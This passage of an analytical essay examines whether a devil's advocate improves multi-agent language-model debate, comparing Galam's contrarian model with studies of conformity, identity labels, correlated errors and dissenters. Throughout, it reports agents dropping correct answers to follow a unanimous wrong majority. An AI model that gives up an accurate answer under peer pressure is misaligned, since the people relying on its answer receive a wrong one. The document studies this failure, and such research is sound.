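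Still, other results support the idea that an agent's text can differ from its position. Ni and Zou found that agents that adopted the majority's answer often still represented a step toward their original one. Qian found that after a peer's objection, the probability Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option stayed close to 100%. But when Qian asked it to rate its own earlier statement, its most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Another model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. A dissenter might therefore make some agents less attached to their reasons without changing any recorded answer.

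### A dissenter that others can recognise

Galam's contrarians are "undistinguishable to others" (Borghesi and Galam), so the other agents cannot discount their opinions. In a language-model debate, however, the transcript may label an agent as the devil's advocate, and even without a label, the agent's repeated objections may reveal its role.

A reader has good reason to discount objections from a known advocate. A sincere objection is evidence because an agent is more likely to object when the answer is wrong. An advocate objects either way, so only its arguments can be evidence. In the CODA model, if 40% of the choices an agent sees oppose its own, its log-odds grow by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 steps per observation. If the agent gives those opponents half weight because it knows they are advocates, its log-odds grow by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 steps, and it becomes certain twice as fast.

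Language models do react to labels. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages so that an agent saw its peer's text as its own earlier answer and vice versa. This multiplied the odds in favour of the relabelled text by 2.1 to 3.7 in three models. Describing a peer as having a good record on similar questions, instead of a poor one, multiplied the odds of the peer's answer by 1.8 to 6.7. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public had a smaller effect in every model, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

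Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extended their model of agents that keep a count for each answer. In the extended model, an agent can add different amounts for its own last answer and for a peer's. Suppose it has three counts for its own answer and two for the peer's. If it adds 1 for each, it repeats its own answer with probability 4/7, or 57%. If it adds 1 for its own and 3 for the peer's, that probability falls to 4/9, or 44%, although the messages have the same content.

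To remove this effect, Choi and colleagues deleted the labels marking which answer was an agent's own. With labels, a Qwen2.5 32B agent that disagreed with its peer on MMLU questions adopted the peer's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own. Without them, the difference was 2 points. Most agents in this study favoured their peers' answers, whereas those in Batra and colleagues' study favoured text labelled as their own. Neither study tested the label "devil's advocate", but both suggest that an engineer can restore much of the missing assumption by leaving names and roles out of the transcript, which is much harder to do in a human meeting.

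### Few agents and one transcript

The critical share of contrarians in Galam's model depends on agents moving into new random groups at every update. A debate keeps the same few agents together, which changes the result even under Galam's own rule. Suppose a group has three ordinary agents, who adopt the majority view after each vote, and two permanent contrarians, who take the opposite side. After the first vote, the three ordinary agents agree. They are a majority of the five, so they win every later vote despite the contrarians.

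Majority rule describes what happens inside a debate fairly well. Batra and colleagues looked at groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement. Depending on the language model, 73% to 83% of these groups agreed on the initial majority's answer. In Galam's model, all of them would. But a debate lacks that model's reshuffling, which would bring its members into contact with agents who had not read the same messages.

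Agents who share a transcript also come to share their errors. To measure this, Batra and colleagues used the correlation ρ between agents' being right or wrong on the same questions. Three agents are then worth

n = 3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. If their errors are unrelated, n is 3, and if they are always right or wrong together, it is 1. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, n was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. It was between 1.70 and 2.10 when they had reconsidered alone equally often. Even alone, copies of one model were usually worth no more than two independent voters.

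Shared errors limit what a dissenter can do. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65% of them, agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions, and in another 17% a right answer came up but the final step missed it. That leaves at most 18% in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus. Breaking unanimity would most directly prevent this last kind of failure. When agents share a wrong assumption, the group needs a correction, and a devil's advocate running on the same model probably can't supply one, like the dissenter in the factory example who doesn't know the true cause.

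### What a dissenter still does

A good defence of the analogy is that one dissenter breaks a group's unanimity whether its members exchange text or numbers, and each of the dissenter's messages gives the others something to weigh against their agreement. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) found that a dissenter's presence can matter more than anything else about the messages. The paper used 400 multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with at least 80% confidence when alone. When three other models all argued for the same wrong answer, Llama switched to it on 76% of the questions. A single dissenter with correct arguments lowered the switching rate by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on whether the messages reached Llama as part of a user's request, as its own earlier output or as the result of a software tool.

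Much of the pressure seems to have come from unanimity itself. Three unattributed arguments for the wrong answer made Llama switch on 36% of questions. Adding a sentence stating that all three agreed raised this to 81%. Naming the models behind the arguments had no further effect. A dissenter makes such a sentence untrue. Having a dissenter protected Llama less reliably when the arguments did not come from a user. With three peers wrong and one right, Llama switched 47.5 points more often when the messages appeared as its own earlier output than when they appeared in the user's request.

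*LLMs Trust Their Own* found almost no benefit from an ally in the same group as the majority. But its models gave in far less often to begin with, so an ally had less conformity to prevent.

Results from Ko and colleagues may explain why an ally's effect varies so much. The table, again for Qwen2.5 14B, compares facing five opponents with facing four opponents and one peer who tried to answer correctly.

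| Questions | Accuracy when alone | Five opponents | Four opponents and one honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, evidence missing | 99% | 7% | 57% |
| BBQ gender, evidence given | 83% | 20% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 42% | 8% | 13% |

The honest peer runs on the same model as the deciding agent, so it is nearly always right on the first kind of question and wrong more often than right on the last. That explains part of the difference, but not the middle row, where the peer was usually right and still helped little. The opponents there argued against evidence in the story, evidently so convincingly that a single correct answer had little effect.

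Breaking unanimity is enough when agents would answer correctly on their own and abandon that answer mainly because everyone else disagrees. In the experiments where breaking unanimity worked best, the dissenter also defended the right answer. A contrarian would defend it only while the majority was wrong, and would argue against it once the group had accepted it.

Lowering the group's certainty is easier. When agreement makes the agents more certain, any objection they take seriously helps, even one that argues for a wrong cause, as in the factory example. But the dissenter has to keep objecting, and a language model may stop when the facts favour the group. If the model has a strong prior against the objection, the dissenter also needs arguments that would persuade an agent answering alone.
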